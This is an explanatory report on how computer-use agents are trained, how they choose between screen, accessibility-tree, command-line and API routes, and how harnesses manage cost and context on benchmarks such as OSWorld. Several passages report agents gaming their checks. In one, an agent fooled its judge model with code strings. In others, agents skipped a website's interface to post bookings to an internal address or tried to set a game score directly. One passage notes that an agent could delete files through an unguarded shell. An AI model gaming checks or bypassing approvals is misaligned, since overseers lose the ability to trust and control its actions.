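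The number and variety of tasks matter too. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generated 32,112 tasks with scripted checkers in 110 environments, most of them imitations of web applications. A model that practised on 12,000 tasks reached a higher peak performance than versions given 3,000 or 1,400. In a separate imitation experiment, 3,000 recordings from 80 environments worked modestly better than 3,000 from 10 environments, and doubling the recordings from the 80 environments to 6,000 produced a considerably larger gain. The paper concludes that quantity can't replace variety, but it did not make the direct comparison by testing 6,000 recordings from the 10 environments.

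Training on CUA-Gym raised the larger of two models from 62.2% to 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified. Its score on WebArena, whose websites were not part of the training, rose only from 54.0% to 56.0%. The smaller model also began to batch its actions, going from about one per response to between 1.4 and 1.9, although it was not directly rewarded for this. This was probably because attempts that finished within the step limit scored better.

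### When the checker is wrong

A script that checks the end state can accept any route to the right result, whether the agent used menus or shortcuts. It can also easily apply the same standard to thousands of attempts. But someone has to write a checker for each task, and *OSReward* (2026) points out that many real tasks have no checkable outcome. A script can confirm that an agent sent an email, for example, but not that the email was tactful.

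Another model can act as the judge, but this is less reliable. In *VeriCUA* (2026), judges given instructions but no special training, ranging from a small 4B model to GPT-5.4, agreed with the reference verdicts only 68% to 70% of the time. A judge that sees only screenshots also can't verify anything they don't show.

Scripts make mistakes too. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that OSWorld's developers spent over 400 hours checking their tasks before release and still received about 300 reports of problems. Some scripts rejected correct work. One task asked for double spacing in two paragraphs, and its script didn't allow for both reasonable ways of treating the empty line between them. Others rejected equivalent spreadsheet formulas because they were written differently. In training, errors like these give a correct attempt a below-average score, which makes the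 model less likely to repeat it. A human expert who reviewed attempts from Lv and colleagues' training tasks agreed with the scripts in 82.5% of cases.

Accepting bad work can be worse, because the model may learn to produce more of it. If a checker only tests whether `report.pdf` exists, an empty file scores as high as a finished report. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a case in which a language model judged part of an agent's work. The agent learned to insert increasingly complicated strings of code into its tool calls, which caused the judge to accept wrong answers. The developers fixed this by adding a check on style.

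Random errors in the verdicts do less harm than errors a model can exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments on both. In one, most models still learned with up to 40% of the verdicts reversed at random, although one model collapsed at 30%. In another, on mathematics, the model found answers that its judge wrongly accepted, 88% of which were empty, and training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs. The exact figures may not carry over to screen control.

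For CUA-Gym, Wang and colleagues tried to prevent such loopholes by dividing the work between two AI agents. One builds the starting state and a correct final state. The other writes the checker without seeing how the first agent built them. The checker must score the starting state 0 and the final state 1, and an automatic scan rejects known shortcuts, such as awarding points just because a file exists. Other models then review the task, and a strong model attempts it.

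The checker tests only the final state. An agent that deletes a folder and rebuilds it with the expected contents can earn the same score as one that edits a single file, so training does not favor the more careful method.

### What the laboratories don't disclose

Commercial developers publish much less about how they train their models. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra mentions pre-training, reinforcement learning and "targeted training for professional environments", but not how many recordings or practice tasks the company used, or how it scored them. Wang and colleagues complained in *OpenCUA* that the training data, designs and development processes of the leading systems were closed, which makes the systems' limitations and risks harder for outsiders to study.

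Open resources are growing. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines 12 benchmarks and over 30,000 checkable tasks on one platform, so researchers can use the same harness for training and testing. Work like this shows which methods improve open models. It is not public how closely the training of GPT-6 Astra or Claude resembles those methods.

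## When should an agent use the screen, and when something else?

The training methods above teach models to work from screenshots, but an agent can also read a program's list of controls, run commands, or call an API, which lets one program send another exact commands without using a screen. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends exact calls when they cover the job and the agent is authorised to make them, and the screen otherwise. This is a sensible default, but exact calls are often unavailable or cover only part of the task.

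### The four routes

Working from screenshots, the method described so far, is the most general option because it works for almost anything a person can see and click. But the model's clicks are only approximate, and Anthropic estimates that each screenshot adds roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens to the context.

Browsers and operating systems build the accessibility tree for screen readers. According to Cloudflare's */accessibilityTree*, a page for developers, the tree includes roles, names, values and states. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes a toolset that gives Claude the tree as text:

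```
link "Getting started" [ref_2]
textbox "Search docs" [ref_3]
button "Search" [ref_4]
```

To click the search box, the model sends `ref_3`, and the harness finds that control and clicks it. The model doesn't have to estimate a position, and the reference still works if a late-loading advert pushes the box down the page. If the page changes so much that the reference no longer applies, the call fails. Playwright, a browser automation tool, returns an error with a suggestion to take a new snapshot of the page, whereas a misplaced click returns only "OK".

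The tree contains only what the page exposes. Anthropic says it often has no useful entry for content such as embedded video, remote desktops and interfaces that a page draws on a "canvas", which is effectively one large picture. For these, Claude has to go back to screenshots and coordinates.

On a command line, the model writes a command or a short program and the harness runs it. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that combines commands with screen control, lists the results as the normal output, any error messages and an exit status, which is a code indicating whether the command succeeded. Commands are fast and exact, and a script can process three thousand rows as easily as three. But the agent needs an account on the machine and access to its files, which is usually more access than the task requires. The model also gets no picture of the result unless it requests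 one.

An API returns structured data. The agent needs credentials to use it and can perform only the operations that the API's developer built, such as `create_calendar_event` in the calendar example.

Developers used to write separate code to connect each service to each harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for these connections. A program called an MCP server lists its tools in this format, and any harness that supports the protocol can offer them to its model. *GUI-360°* (2025), a dataset for training agents, includes Word, Excel and PowerPoint operations offered this way, such as changing a cell's value or inserting a table. MCP standardises only the connection, so a call may still end in a click on a web page. Playwright's MCP server, for example, operates the browser through its accessibility tree.

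| Route | What the model receives | What typically goes wrong | Speed and precision | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | screenshots | a click misses and nothing reports an error | slow, approximate | the screen, mouse and keyboard |
| Accessibility tree | a text list of controls | a control is missing from the list | faster, exact for listed controls | a browser or operating system that exposes the tree |
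| Command line | output and error messages | a command has a side effect, or no command exists for the job | fast, exact | an account on the machine and its files |
| API, including over MCP | structured data | the operation is missing, or the model fills in the wrong input | fast, exact | credentials and an API that someone has built |

### One task by each route

Suppose a supplier's website shows a form with three amounts: 1,250 for travel, 8,640 for equipment and 2,075 for training. The user wants them in cells B2 to B4 of a budget spreadsheet.

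An agent using the screen takes a screenshot of the form, zooms in if the digits are small, switches to the spreadsheet and clicks on B2. It types each amount and presses Return, then saves the file and takes another screenshot. The model could misread 8,640 as 8,840. If its click lands one row too low, all three amounts go into the wrong cells and no error message appears. Anthropic warns that complex spreadsheet operations may take several attempts.

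The accessibility tree provides the amounts as text, so there are no blurred digits to misread. Entering them in the spreadsheet is harder. If the spreadsheet is a web application that draws its grid on a canvas, the tree may have no entry for B2, and if it is a desktop program, a browser tool can't reach it. The tree would be much more useful for copying from the spreadsheet into the form. Anthropic's `form_input` tool can fill a field, tick a box or choose a dropdown option by its visible text without using the mouse.

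On the command line, entering the amounts takes a few lines of Python:

```
from openpyxl import load_workbook

book = load_workbook("budget.xlsx")
sheet = book["Q2"]
sheet["B2"], sheet["B3"], sheet["B4"] = 1250, 8640, 2075
book.save("budget.xlsx")
```

The difficult part here is reading the form. If the form is behind a login, the script needs the user's session, and if the page builds its content with JavaScript, downloading it may not return the amounts. The script also writes to column B even if a colleague has since inserted a new column there, a change that would be obvious in a screenshot.

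Through APIs, the job could take two calls, one to get the form's data and one to update the cells. But many suppliers' websites have no public API. Even where one exists, the model might choose the wrong field and fill the cell with the amount before tax when the user wanted the total.

A sensible agent would mix the routes here. It could read the form through the tree, write the cells with a script and check the finished sheet with a screenshot.

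### What the comparisons show

A Microsoft comparison found that agents using APIs were faster, while agents using the screen were more flexible (The Decoder, *Microsoft finds API agents are faster but GUI agents more flexible*). The difference is hard to measure because tests of screen agents and tests of command-line agents usually involve different tasks. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of agent the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with the same starting files and final checks.

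| Model | Through the screen | Through commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |

Agents did clearly better through the screen, although they were slower. GPT-5.4 took an average of 456 seconds per task through the screen and 254 through commands. But the command-line agents had to use ready-made commands from *CLI-Anything* (2026), a project that builds command-line versions of graphical programs. They could not write whatever scripts they liked or edit files directly, so the Python script above would have broken the rules. These restrictions probably explain why GPT-5.4 completed 61.1% of the spreadsheet tasks through the screen and none of them through commands.

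The causes of failure support the same conclusion. Among 80 failed command-line attempts, 93.8% failed because a command was missing or didn't work as documented. When Zhou and colleagues repaired the commands, the best command-line score rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They used information from the grading scripts to decide what to repair, so 69.3% is an upper bound that ordinary users shouldn't expect to reach. In 61.3% of the failed screen attempts, the agent got the sequence of steps wrong, for example by skipping a confirmation. In the rest, it couldn't find the right control.

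If missing commands explain most of the gap, it should nearly disappear when both routes offer the same operations. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, tested this with four programs they had built for tasks such as navigating a 3D scene or marking objects in a video. With the same Gemini model and the same underlying operations, the screen and API versions scored within four points of each other, and the screen version scored higher on two of the four tasks. The programs were unusual and their interfaces were made for the experiment, so the result may not carry over to an old accounting package. But it suggests that, for recent models, the operations an interface offers matter more than whether the model has to click.

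### Why screen control persists

A lot of software was built only for people. GitHub (2026) gave this reason in October when it added computer use to Copilot, its programming assistant, as a public preview for macOS and Windows. Copilot already worked through files and commands, but it needed computer use to operate older and screen-only software that has no API, command line or MCP connection.

Copilot's version reads both the application's accessible content and its visual appearance, then clicks, types, scrolls and drags. On a Mac, the user has to grant it the Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions, and Copilot asks for approval before it controls an application. In GitHub's demonstration, it works through an expense report in Safari.

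A command-line or API route may also exist but be unavailable to the user. An employee may be able to log in to a company's booking system but have no credentials for its API. An agent that uses the screen can work through the employee's login, but this also gives it access to everything else behind that login.

### Why products combine routes

Anthropic sells two overlapping toolsets. The desktop toolset has the 17 screen actions described earlier. The browser toolset has 27 tools by default, including ones that open a web address, read the accessibility tree and find a control from a description such as "add to cart button". Anthropic recommends the browser toolset for tasks that stay inside web pages and the desktop toolset for tasks that need other programs. For only reading a page, it recommends a simpler tool that fetches the text without a browser.

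Developers can offer both toolsets in the same request, but they measure coordinates from different points. In the earlier example, a desktop click at (640, 60) landed in the browser's address bar. The browser toolset counts from the top left corner of the page, so (640, 60) would be near the top of the page's content. Its screenshots don't include the address bar, and the model opens a site with `navigate` instead. This is another reason each call carries the name of its toolset.

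Four more browser tools are off unless the developer enables them. They run JavaScript in the page, upload files, read the browser's error log, and read its network traffic. Anthropic's example for desktop use also includes a shell and a text editor, which Claude typically uses alongside the screen.

A model with several routes available can choose the wrong one. Anthropic lists tool selection among the things Claude gets wrong. *HybridCUA* (2026) addresses this in training by rewarding the choice of interface as well as the finished task. Combining routes also makes permissions harder to enforce. If a harness requires the user's approval for any click on "Delete" but runs every shell command without it, the agent can still delete a file through the shell.

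### Do agents avoid the interface?

Steelman Labs' essay *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) starts from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop tasks on which the best model at the time fully completed only 20.6% of tasks. Steelman Labs calls the usual response, larger models and more tokens, a "dead end". The company is developing a rival kind of agent, so it has a commercial interest in the essay's conclusion.

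According to Steelman Labs, agents mostly work around interfaces instead of using them. When GPT-5.5 had to book a hotel suite, it ran JavaScript to read the website's source code, found the internal address that receives reservations and sent one there directly. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to play a game, but tried to set the score to 150 instead. Steelman Labs considers these workarounds harder than the clicks they replace, and infers that models use them because they can't operate an interface as well as an ordinary person.

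As evidence, it cites WebGames, a set of simple tasks that need ordinary reactions and motor control. People succeed more than 95% of the time, while models do far worse, and according to the company, adding tokens or parameters doesn't narrow the gap. Its remedy is to split the agent into a large model for planning and a fast one for operating the mouse and keyboard.

The essay gives striking examples but no count to support its claim that agents bypassed most of the tasks. It also treats very different workarounds alike. Editing the user's own spreadsheet with a script is often the better method, and some tasks in the older OSWorld don't need the screen either. Sending a reservation to an undocumented address is riskier, because the agent might skip a warning or check that the website would have shown before booking.

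Results since July have weakened part of the argument. GPT-6 Astra's score on ScreenSpot-Pro suggests that imprecise pointing is a much smaller problem than it was. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed agents that had only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. At a low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra averaged 90.8% on a sample of OSWorld tasks, taking about 90 seconds per task. At a higher setting, it averaged 75.0% on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 15 minutes per task. Those averages include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so the 75.0% isn't comparable to Steelman Labs' 20.6%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists a score of 86.0% for Claude Fable 5, which worked without the accessibility tree or a separate channel for code.

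These scores don't show whether the agents used the interface as its designers intended, because an agent with a keyboard can open a terminal and type commands. In Steelman Labs' own game example, Claude used an ordinary typing action to search the game's code.

The claim about tokens is too broad for software that waits for the agent. Aggarwal and colleagues increased Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on OSWorld 2.0 from 35.3% to 59.9% by raising its reasoning level from low to medium. Going from medium to high added only 0.2 points and took 49% longer.

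Steelman Labs' claims about screens that keep moving are much better supported. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small games, including one in which the player enters a code on a keyboard that keeps rotating. They could run each game at normal speed, slow it down, or pause it while the model was thinking.

| GPT-6 Astra, highest reasoning setting | Games completed |
|---|---|
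| Normal speed | 9% |
| 16 times slower | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 75% |
| Normal speed, allowed to write code | 31% |

With reasoning set to low, the score at normal speed fell only from 9% to 8%. One of the researchers played a random 20 of the games for the first time and completed 45%. The model can evidently work out most of the games and operate their controls, but it responds too slowly. That fits Steelman Labs' diagnosis, and OSWorld can't reveal the problem because its tasks pause between actions.

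The last row gives less support to the company's remedy. When allowed to use code, GPT-6 Astra wrote scripts that watched the screen and acted between the model's responses. On the rotating keyboard, a script found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. The agent had in effect built its own fast component, but its score of 31% is still far below the paused score.

A small dedicated model can help too. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) added a watcher model with 0.8 billion parameters that decides when the agent should look at the screen again. On OSWorld, it cut wasted time by 53% with about the same success rate. On a benchmark of changing web pages, it raised success from 39.5% to 44.2% for an agent with a large model. These results support giving some of the work to a separate model, but the watcher only handles the timing of observations,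 so they don't test Steelman Labs' more ambitious proposal of a separate model for all the clicking and dragging.

### Designing software for agents

Developers can also change the software instead of the agent. In their May 2026 study, Liu and colleagues started from ten widely used rules of thumb for interface design by the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen. They judged that five of these, such as consistency and preventing errors, help agents as they stand. The other five, such as keeping the system's status visible, need adapting. The team proposed four additions:

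- Keep important states visible in a form that an agent can recognise from a single screenshot.
- Keep layouts stable and controls consistent. In one example, buttons for rotating and moving an image replaced dragging.
- Provide explicit controls for going forward, going back and recovering from a mistake, without hidden shortcuts or gestures.
- Provide short, easily found documentation, and present common procedures as explicit skills that the agent can follow.

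The team's paired interfaces were versions of a simple word processor. Three agents attempted tasks in them, with at most 30 steps per attempt. Two ran on small open models, and the third, Agent-S3, used GPT-5.4 mini for planning and a small UI-TARS model for pointing. Each entry below gives the success rate before and after the change.

| Change to the interface | Qwen3-VL-8B | OpenCUA-7B | Agent-S3 |
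|---|---|---|---|
| Visible states | 13% → 31% | 12% → 32% | 26% → 49% |
| Stable layout and controls | 26% → 38% | 13% → 23% | 18% → 45% |
| Explicit steps | 10% → 30% | 15% → 35% | 20% → 40% |
| Documentation and skills | 3% → 38% | 8% → 23% | 18% → 41% |
| All four | 13% → 59% | 12% → 54% | 21% → 61% |

With all four changes, the average time per task also fell, from 129 to 62 seconds for Qwen3-VL and from 280 to 140 seconds for Agent-S3. Single changes affected speed less consistently, and a few made an agent slower.

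These gains are probably larger than they would be in a typical application, because the team wrote the tasks to depend on the parts of the interface it had changed. The agents were also weak by late 2026 standards, and a model that already recognises unlabelled icons and recovers from mistakes has less to gain. People who compared the old and new versions mostly rated them equal in appearance and usability, but they judged from screenshots and recorded steps, so their ratings are weaker evidence than if they had done the tasks themselves.

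The changes also require a developer who is willing to make them. Someone who maintains an application could add clearer buttons or even an API. Software that nobody maintains will get neither, so agents will have to operate it as it is.

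## How do designers keep a long task affordable and on course?

An agent that works through a screen may need hundreds of turns to finish a job, and the harness resends the history on each turn. Resending the history makes long tasks expensive, and having so many turns gives the agent many chances to lose track of what the user wanted. Designers have several remedies, but most remove history that the model may need later.

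### What resending the history costs

Suppose that the fixed part of each request, mainly the tool definitions, takes $b$ tokens, that each screenshot takes $s$ tokens, and that the task takes $N$ turns. The first request contains no screenshots, the second contains one, and the last contains $N-1$. The total input is then

$$Nb + s\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls on the benchmark's long tasks, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld. With $b$ = 4,500 and $s$ = 1,500, which fit Anthropic's figures for its desktop toolset, 30 turns take about 0.79 million tokens and 318 turns take about 77 million. The longer task has about eleven times as many turns but uses 98 times as many tokens, because the second term grows with the square of $N$.

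The formula applies when every turn adds one screenshot and the harness never removes anything. It leaves out the model's output, which has its own price and also adds to the history.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model costs $8 per million input tokens. At this price, the two tasks would cost:

| Turns | Input tokens | All at full price | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.79 million | $6.30 | $0.63 |
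| 318 | 77 million | $616 | $20 |

If the model wrote as much as Opus 4.7 did, about 150,000 tokens per task, the output would add $6 to the cost of the longer task.

The history can also outgrow the context window. By the last turn of the longer task, it would contain 480,000 tokens. Anthropic estimates that well under 100 screenshots can fill a 200,000-token window, so a harness with a window that size has to remove part of the history regardless of cost.

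### Caching

The figures in the last column of the table are much lower because nearly all of each request repeats the previous one, and prompt caching makes repeated input cheaper. The provider stores its processed version of the beginning of a request and reuses it the next time. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* listed cached input at a tenth of the ordinary price, with a 25% surcharge for storing new input. In September, the company cut the price of cached input by 75%, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). For Fable 5.2, cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the ordinary price. The table assumes that the surcharge is still 25% and that the cache works on every turn.

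At Opus 4.7's price of $5 per million tokens, the formula gives $385 for 318 turns without caching and about $41 with it. The estimate with caching is close to the average cost of real runs in *OSWorld 2.0*, about $36 per task.

With caching, the provider can reuse its earlier processing of a request only up to the first change, and must process everything after that point again. Changing a tool's description therefore invalidates the whole cache, because the tool definitions come first. Anthropic recommends placing one cache marker after the tool definitions and up to three more on recent tool results, so that an earlier one can still be used if a later one fails.

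The stored copy also expires five minutes after its last use, unless the developer pays more to keep it for an hour. Suppose an agent with 200 screenshots in its history waits six minutes for the user to approve a purchase. At Fable 5.2's prices, reading that history from the stored copy would have cost about 6 cents, but processing and storing it again costs about $3.

### Dropping old screenshots

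Most screenshots are of little use after the model has acted on them, so a harness can replace old ones with a short note such as "[Image omitted]". Keeping the latest three and dropping one each turn works badly with caching. The dropped image comes just before the three that remain, so the provider has to process all three at full price, rather than only the newest.

Anthropic's solution is to prune in groups. The harness lets screenshots build up to 28, replaces the oldest 25 in one pass, then waits until there are 28 again. This breaks the cache once every 25 turns instead of every turn, but each request includes more old screenshots. When cached input cost a tenth of the ordinary price, including 20 old screenshots cost as much as processing two new ones. Now that cached input costs a fortieth, including 20 costs only half as much as processing one new one, so there is less reason to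 prune just to save money.

The model can't look at a dropped screenshot again, which Anthropic considers acceptable for tasks of under about 50 actions. In another guide, Anthropic describes clearing as a method for old results that the agent can fetch again. The agent can fetch a file or a settings page again, but often not a confirmation message that appeared once and then closed.

On the newest Claude models, including Fable 5.2, removing a screenshot in the harness also invalidates all the reasoning the model wrote after it, so Anthropic advises developers against it. They can have Anthropic's servers clear old tool results instead. This breaks the cache too, but Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting for the minimum number of tokens to clear, so that the saving makes up for losing the cache. Screenshots cleared this way still count towards the limits on a request, including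 the stricter size limit that applies to each image once there are more than 20.

### Summaries and notes

A harness can also replace the older part of the history with a summary, a technique developers call compaction. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens becomes a summary of 2,000 to 3,000. Compaction cuts cost and may also improve the agent's work, since Anthropic's *Compaction overview* says that response quality falls as a conversation grows.

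A summary that short has to leave out almost everything, and the model writes it before it is clear what later steps will require. "Collected the three travel receipts" is accurate but doesn't help if a later form requires the booking reference on the second receipt. Anthropic considers summaries less suitable for tasks that depend on precise recall of early details or on the exact state of many variables.

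To reduce the losses, Anthropic published a template for these summaries in which each part prevents a particular failure. The summary should keep the user's instructions word for word, including everything the user prohibited, because an agent that loses them drifts from the task. It should list errors and their fixes, such as that the Submit button doesn't work until the Terms box is ticked, so that the agent doesn't repeat the failed attempt. It should also count finished and remaining items so that the agent doesn't start again or skip some. In the newer version of compaction, the harness can keep the latest turns unchanged and have the summary written while the agent continues working. Anthropic recommends summarising only occasionally because each summary changes the start of the history, which invalidates the cache.

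Notes kept outside the history are a safer place for exact details. Claude can be given a memory tool for this, and it receives a warning to save what it needs to files when the history approaches the clearing threshold. OpenAI introduced a similar feature for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, its programming agent. The model keeps notes across context windows and can search the earlier windows, so it can find a requirement that it never wrote down. Details that a summary would lose are still available, but the model must detect that something is missing before it can search for it.

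### Fewer turns, smaller histories

Batch actions reduce $N$. *OSWorld 2.0* compares the same models with and without them. The partial score is the share of a task's checkpoints that the agent met, averaged over all tasks.

| Model | Turns | Tool calls | Cost per task | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, single actions | 191 | 191 | $76 | 49.3% |
| Opus 4.8, batched | 103 | 482 | $72 | 54.8% |
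| Opus 4.7, single actions | 318 | 318 | $36 | 49.1% |
| Opus 4.7, batched | 161 | 597 | $34 | 48.9% |

Batching roughly halved the number of turns but saved only about 5% of the cost. Under the formula, input would have fallen by about three quarters if each turn still added one screenshot. But the batched agents made about twice as many tool calls, and the results of those calls may have filled the history almost as quickly as before. The clearer benefit is fewer round trips, though batching also risks the unnoticed misclicks described earlier.

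Designers can also divide the task among several agents, each with its own history. By the formula, ten agents that take 32 turns each use about 9 million input tokens, compared with 77 million for one agent that takes 318 turns. But each agent has only the information the lead agent passed on, and the lead agent gets back only a report, so a constraint can be lost in either direction. The evidence that dividing the task improves results is modest. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, helper agents improved Opus 4.6's results by 2.8% over its best runs without them.

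A cheaper model can also operate the computer and consult a stronger one when it needs a plan. In Anthropic's version, the stronger model has no tools and gives only written advice. The cheaper model tends not to consult it, so Anthropic suggests adding a reminder after about 20 turns without a consultation.

Developers can also set how much the model reasons before acting. In Anthropic's internal tests of its 4.6 models, medium effort came close to the highest success rate with about half the output tokens of high effort. Low effort used fewer tokens than no reasoning because the model had fewer mistakes to correct.

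### Staying on course

A step limit stops an agent that is going round in circles. There is some evidence from programming that long runs are a bad sign. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much output as the median successful one. But a limit can also stop an agent that is making progress. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial scores for the same models at three limits:

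| Step limit | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20.3% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| 300 | 39.8% | 35.8% | 49.5% |
| 500 | 49.1% | 41.5% | 49.5% |

The two Claude models took one action per step and often needed more than 150 steps. GPT-5.5 batches its actions and averaged 95 steps, so a 150-step limit made little difference to it. At that limit, GPT-5.5 would look more than twice as good as Opus 4.7, although they score about the same when both have enough steps to finish. Since one step can contain many actions, a step limit also only loosely restricts how much an agent can do or spend.

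Taking a screenshot after every step catches individual mistakes but lengthens the history. If a batch of actions doesn't end with a screenshot, the harness can attach one to the last result, so the model doesn't need a separate round trip to get one.

A task can fail even when each step succeeds. In an expense task from *OSWorld 2.0*, the agent read the rules, compared the receipts with the bank charges and submitted the claim, but the claim could still have wrong fields or missing documents. The agent therefore also needs to check the final result against the original request. Agents currently do little to correct themselves. Every model analysed for *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, runs that tested the code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success. Testing may not have caused the difference,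 since an agent that is close to a solution may also be more likely to test it.

A written plan can keep the goal and the remaining steps in the model's context. Anthropic describes making one by demonstration. A person records the task once, and the harness gives Claude the steps with screenshots that mark each click with a blue circle. The developer can tell Claude to follow the steps exactly and stop if the page has changed, to adapt them, or to treat them only as hints towards the goal. The screenshots add to the cost, so Anthropic suggests summarising long recordings first.

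Plans can go out of date while the agent is following them. In one purchasing task in *OSWorld 2.0*, chat messages that arrived mid-task changed the approval rules, the budget and the choice of suppliers. Agents often kept to decisions made under the old rules. A harness that refreshes the plan only when it summarises the history would miss such changes, so the agent also has to check for new messages and revise the plan itself.

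When information is missing, the agent should usually ask, but stopping to wait for an answer wastes time. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question in Codex and continue with the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions about minor points and waits on consequential ones. This works only if the model can distinguish minor points, such as a file name, from consequential ones, such as the recipient of a payment, where a wrong assumption may be hard to undo.

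### How long a task takes

OpenAI simulated how long its models would take on OSWorld 2.0 tasks that work without internet access. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and reached a partial score of 72.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and reached 65.7%. A skilled person takes about 1.6 hours to complete the median task in the full benchmark, whereas the models' times include tasks they did not fully complete.

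These times depend heavily on the set-up. The timed runs by Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, described earlier, averaged about 15 minutes with GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark. Waiting for the screen to update can take much of the time. The standard set-up in *OSWorld 2.0* pauses for three seconds after each action, which adds up to about 16 minutes over 318 actions.

Developers can pay for speed. The fast modes for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 cost twice the standard price, and make Astra up to 2 times as fast and Fable up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI also redesigned the Codex harness. It reports that on Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, Astra in the new harness completes tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the old one. Because the model and the harness changed together, the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

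### Tests that change only the harness

Researchers have to keep the model fixed to measure the harness's effect alone. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three programming harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated runs without changing anything, because an agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks each time.

On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as running the same harness again. Changing the model altered 26%. No harness was best overall, but some scored unusually high or low with particular models. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the others on a larger set of tasks, probably because it didn't let the model continue a response that had hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent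 on the hard tasks.

The harness's effect on cost also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every request, while mini-SWE-agent sends only 800. Yet mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code. This is consistent with the formula, in which a smaller $b$ saves little if $N$ rises.

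In the same experiment, mini-SWE-agent, which doesn't summarise the history, ended 11 of 45 attempts with one model because the context window was full. The other harnesses do summarise and lost at most one attempt this way. But they failed most of those 11 tasks too, so freeing up context rarely led to a solution.

Other tests on code found that the harness had a similarly small effect on success. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, while the model explained 2.7% and the task 32%. But one model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports differences of 0 to 8 points in success and a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. It used only 50 tasks, and Liu and Han's repeated runs suggest that chance alone could produce success differences of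 that size.

All of these agents worked mainly with text, so the results may not apply to screen control, where screenshots fill the history faster. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) reports a small on-screen test in which the same model attempted 32 simple tasks, such as ticking boxes, with two versions of a harness. One version reused stored click positions once, and the other kept them for longer. Both completed the same 15 tasks, but the version that kept positions for longer used 23% fewer input tokens. With so few tasks, the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 45%.

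## How much computer work can agents complete?

In the tests above, changing the harness affected cost more than success. Success depends more on the model, and most of all on how long and complicated the tasks are. The best systems now complete about nine in ten tasks on OSWorld, where most tasks take a person a few minutes. On its successor, OSWorld 2.0, the typical task takes a person well over an hour, and the best agent at the launch in June 2026 completed about one task in five.

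### How an OSWorld task works

The XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released *OSWorld* in April 2024 with 369 tasks in real programs, including a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. Eight of them need Google Drive, which is awkward to set up, so most evaluations use the other 361.

Each task runs in an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine that begins in a fixed state, for instance with a presentation open. The agent receives an instruction, such as "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please," and works until it stops or runs out of steps. A script written for that task then checks the machine, in this example for the two extra slides.

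The script doesn't check how the agent completed the task, so an agent that edits the file with code gets the same mark as one that clicks through the menus. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the program lacks the required feature, and the agent is supposed to report that the task can't be done.

Most of the tasks are small. In the original study, people took a median of about two minutes per task. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark task by task, cites a count of the fewest actions (clicks, keystrokes and text entries) that each task requires. The median is six, which is enough to fill the background layer of an image with green. Only about 12% of tasks need more than 20. One of the longest, marking students' multiple-choice papers and entering the results in a spreadsheet, needs 104.

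### From 12% to 86%

In the original study, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. By the summer of 2026, several models had passed the human figure.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the original study | 12.24% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, official leaderboard | 86.0% |
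| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, official leaderboard | 90.2% |

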